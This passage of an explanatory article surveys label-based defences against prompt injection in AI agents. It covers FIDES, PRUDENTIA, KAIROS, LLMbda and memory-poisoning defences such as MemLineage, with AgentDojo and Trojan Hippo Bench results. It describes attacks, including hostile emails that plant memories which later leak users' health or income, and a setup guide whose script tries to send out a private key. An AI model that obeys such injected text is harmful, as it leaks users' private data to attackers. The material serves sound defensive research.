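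Nobody can reliably trace a value through a language model, so FIDES assumes that anything in the context may have influenced the model's output. In a simple agent, one untrusted email would therefore make everything the agent did afterwards untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES puts untrusted text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name, as in the dual model pattern. CaMeL fixes the whole plan in advance, whereas the planning model in FIDES chooses one step at a time. It may read a variable's contents if it needs to, but its context then counts as untrusted.

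Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if the decision and its details come from trusted text.
- The agent may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

The second policy limits the harm an injected instruction can do even when the instruction works, since the information can go only to people entitled to it. Many tools need a mixture. For a tool that sends messages, the policy might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the body, so that the agent can forward a summary of an email.

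If the labels and policies are right, these checks hold no matter what the untrusted text contains or how easily the model is fooled. For secret data, FIDES formally guarantees only that it won't flow directly to an outsider. Someone who could observe which tools the agent called might still infer a little about that data.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agents completed:

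| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text in variables lets the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block, except in travel, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed an average of 16 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, and 8 points more with GPT-4o.

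The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so every attack had the right label. The result of zero therefore confirms that the enforcement works when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often a company would label its own mail and files correctly.

### How often a person must still decide

Comparing these systems with an undefended agent is in one way unfair to them, because most products would ask the user before an undefended agent did anything consequential. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore counted the approvals each design would need. They also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES in which the planning model knows the policies and the label of its own context. PRUDENTIA has to justify opening a variable and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.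 These are the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed in all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels, which asks only when a check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, while PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks when approvals were unlimited (73.2% against 75.7%).

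PRUDENTIA needs fewer approvals partly because it lets the user endorse data instead of approving each action. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent opened the email without an endorsement, the agent's context would become untrusted and the user would have to approve all ten actions. PRUDENTIA can instead ask the user to endorse the email, which makes it trusted, and then carry out the ten actions without asking again.

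One careful decision may well be better than ten made while tired, but a user who misses a planted eleventh item approves it along with the other ten. The study doesn't measure this risk. It assumes that people would approve the right actions and stop any that came from an attack, although Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

### Holding an action until more is known

KAIROS, a system that Hempel and colleagues built, tries to recover lost tasks by postponing decisions. It runs an unmodified agent in a virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that leaves the machine. The policy blocks any action that an explicit rule forbids. It allows any other action if the data is permitted to go to its destination and the values that steer the action, such as a recipient, web address or command, come from a trusted source. The text of a summary doesn't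 have to be trusted.

KAIROS holds most other actions. It applies a doubtful file change to a temporary copy and lets the agent continue as if the change had gone through. Before the change becomes permanent, a second language model or a person reviews it together with everything that has happened since.

Hempel and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that follows an online guide to set up a project. The guide includes a step to add a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects have such scripts, so the file alone is poor grounds for refusal. KAIROS holds the script. When the agent saves a version, the script runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks the request, and the reviewing model then discards the script.

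On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, 2.7% of attacks succeeded against KAIROS, and it completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as an agent with no defence. When the researchers had it refuse everything it would otherwise have held, completion fell to 42.7%. The policy alone released 83% of the actions in ordinary tasks, so the reviewing model saw only a minority. (AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so this test used an adapter in place of the real boundary around the virtual machine.)

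The guarantee does not extend to the reviewing model, because that model has to read untrusted text. On another benchmark, an automated attacker rewrote each attack over six rounds and succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful attacks were in tasks where the user had told the agent to do what a document said.

### What labels cannot settle

Someone has to write and maintain the policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden, and it made Willison nervous, who after two decades of work on application security had still not fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud. The shop's owner would have to decide whether a supplier's price list is trusted, who may read the customer records, and which of the agent's tools are consequential. A policy that is too strict also produces extra approval requests, which the owner will soon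 start to approve without reading.

Labels don't make text true, either. Costa and colleagues note that an email could contain an instruction to produce an empty summary. The quarantined model might comply, and the agent would then send the empty summary to the right person. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that the only successful attack against TACIT, LACUNA's predecessor, was of this kind. A user asked an agent to book a hotel, and the reviews contained a planted recommendation for a different one. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted text. The policy allowed this because people generally want to read reviews.

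Even very short answers can also have important consequences. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to a yes or no, and a policy may then let the planning model act on the answer, because one word is too short to contain an injected instruction. This works well for checking whether an email asks for a meeting, but less well for deciding whether to attach an invoice, which is the question the shop's agent got wrong.

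Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in data. In many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent must read a file, such as a bill, and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the payment once the agent has read the file, as designed. By Costa and colleagues' count, the right steps depend on what the agent reads in about 43% of banking and Slack tasks, but only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks. Endorsement is the natural solution here, because the person who will pay the bill should decide whether to trust it.

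The tracking also has to be correct. Garby and colleagues found ways for information to escape CaMeL's labels, both inside its interpreter and in the ordinary code around it. They propose a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every operation passes labels on. A program can raise a value's trust level only through an explicit `endorse` step, which an auditor can look for. A proof checker has verified the guarantees for the interpreter that calls the model. An agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the AgentDojo banking tasks and completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks.

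Labels can get lost when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built systems in which every agent ran CaMeL, and a few attacks still succeeded. This happened because one agent had copied untrusted text into its request to a second agent, which trusted the request as it would a user's. The researchers then gave agents separate channels for instructions and values, and passed the labels along with the values. After this change, none of their attacks succeeded on any of the five models.

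### Labels on stored memory

A memory file passes text between sessions in much the same way. If the harness doesn't label where the text came from, a note based on a customer's email looks like the agent's own work in a later session.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that use this route against a simulated email assistant. A hostile email put text into the assistant's memory, where it had no effect until the user mentioned something private, such as their health or income, in a later session. The assistant then sent that information to the attacker. Without a defence, the attack often worked even after 100 harmless sessions.

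In one of the defences, the harness labelled anything the assistant stored after reading the inbox. A session that retrieved a labelled memory became untrusted itself and could not send email. The researchers tested four types of memory, here with Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Type of memory | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, labels | Average success on ordinary tasks, no defence | Average success on ordinary tasks, labels |
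|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of facts that the assistant edits | 85% | 0% | 74% | 51% |
| Facts that a second model extracts | 80% | 0% | 94% | 65% |
| Searchable pieces of old conversations | 85% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| The most recent conversations in full | 100% | 0% | 86% | 57% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the memory an attack needs also blocks sending. The averages hide a difference between tasks. Tasks that involved only memory were unaffected, but those that required the assistant to read the inbox and then send a reply failed without a person's help. The bicycle shop's agent does little except answer email, so under this policy the owner would have to release every message.

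In this test, labelling a whole session gained little over a cruder defence, in which the harness stored nothing from sessions that had read the inbox. With the cruder defence, at most 5% of attacks succeeded, and average success on ordinary tasks was between 54% and 71%.

Other systems from 2026 track memory in more detail. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each memory item separately, because one label for an entire session would make most of the memory unusable. The system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) saves its record of labels when a session ends and restores it when another session uses the stored notes days later. When an agent writes a file, KAIROS gives the file the combined labels of everything the agent has read so far, so text can't lose its label by passing through a file.

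*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) deals with notes that an agent writes in its own words. The system records which earlier entries influenced each new one, and it blocks sensitive actions that rest on an entry with an untrusted ancestor. The agent can still read such entries and use them for other purposes. In a simulation with scripted attackers, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of memory attack, while a system that only signs each entry to prove who wrote it stopped one. Signatures failed against one of the other two because the agent itself had written the harmful note, after reading text that led it to do so. The line about sending a PDF "with every reply" would also have a valid signature.

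MemLineage's weak point is estimating influence. It scores how strongly an old entry affected a new one and ignores scores below a threshold. The score falls each time an agent summarises its own summaries. In one test, a threshold of 0.3 was low enough after one rewriting, but after five it had to be 0.1. A lower threshold marks more harmless notes as untrusted. Most of the evidence comes from simulations without a live model. In a small test with a live model, on six deliberately vulnerable banking cases, the attack succeeded every time without MemLineage and never with it.

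*PerMIT* (2026) allows only one way to make a good note trusted. The system shows the stored text to the user and, if the user confirms it, saves a new, trusted copy. The original keeps its untrusted label, so the text's source stays on record.

### The shop's notes with labels

In the bicycle shop, labels could keep customers' notes apart, as David C's rule about privileges would, but could also let the owner release a note for wider use. The agent handles each customer's email in a separate session. The harness stores each note separately and labels it with everyone whose text was in the context when the agent wrote it. The harness loads a note automatically only if the current session's customer is the only outsider on the label, or if the owner has confirmed the note.

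Ms Hale's preference then loads when she orders a tyre, but not when someone else asks about opening hours.

The agent would be unlikely to write the line about "every reply" while answering one customer, because it would not see three customers' preferences together. If it wrote the line anyway after one customer's email, the line would affect only that customer. The owner could still let the agent look for general patterns by running a weekly session that reads all the notes. Anything the agent wrote in that session would be labeled with several customers and would wait for the owner's confirmation. The harness could show the owner the line with its sources, and the owner might confirm it, delete it, or change it to "Offer customers a PDF invoice when they order."

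The arrangement depends on separate sessions and separate notes. If the agent handled a whole day's mail in one session, every note would have every customer on its label, and none would load until the owner had confirmed it. The same would happen if the agent merged all its notes into one entry. The arrangement also delays some useful facts. If a supplier writes that it will be closed in August, the agent can't use this when answering customers until the owner has confirmed the note.

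Labels also wouldn't help with a mistake the agent made on its own. If it misread the owner's request to "send invoices as PDFs" as a request to send one every time, the note would still come from a trusted source and load in every session.

### How this differs from a logic/data policy

A logic/data policy has to rule on an edit when the agent makes it, based on little more than the kind of file. A gate that uses labels can wait until a session is about to load the text or act on it. By then the harness can check who wrote the text, which customer the session concerns and what the agent is trying to do.

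The two approaches sort the shop's edits quite differently:

| Edit | Gate based on file type | Gate based on labels |
|---|---|---|
| The note that Ms Hale prefers PDFs | Goes through | Goes through, but loads only in sessions about her |
| The line about "every reply" | Goes through | Goes through, but needs the owner's confirmation before it affects other customers |
| A note of something the owner asked the agent to remember | Goes through | Goes through and loads in every session |
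| A change to the reply script that the owner asked for | Needs approval | Goes through if the agent has read no untrusted text |
| The same change after the agent has read a customer's email | Needs approval | Needs approval |

In the fourth row, the gate based on labels is more lenient, perhaps too lenient, because the agent may still write a faulty script even though the owner's request is trusted. Kolluri and colleagues likewise say that labels in their own system can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check on a model's mistakes. The owner would therefore have good reason to keep the gate on the script and add labels for the notes.
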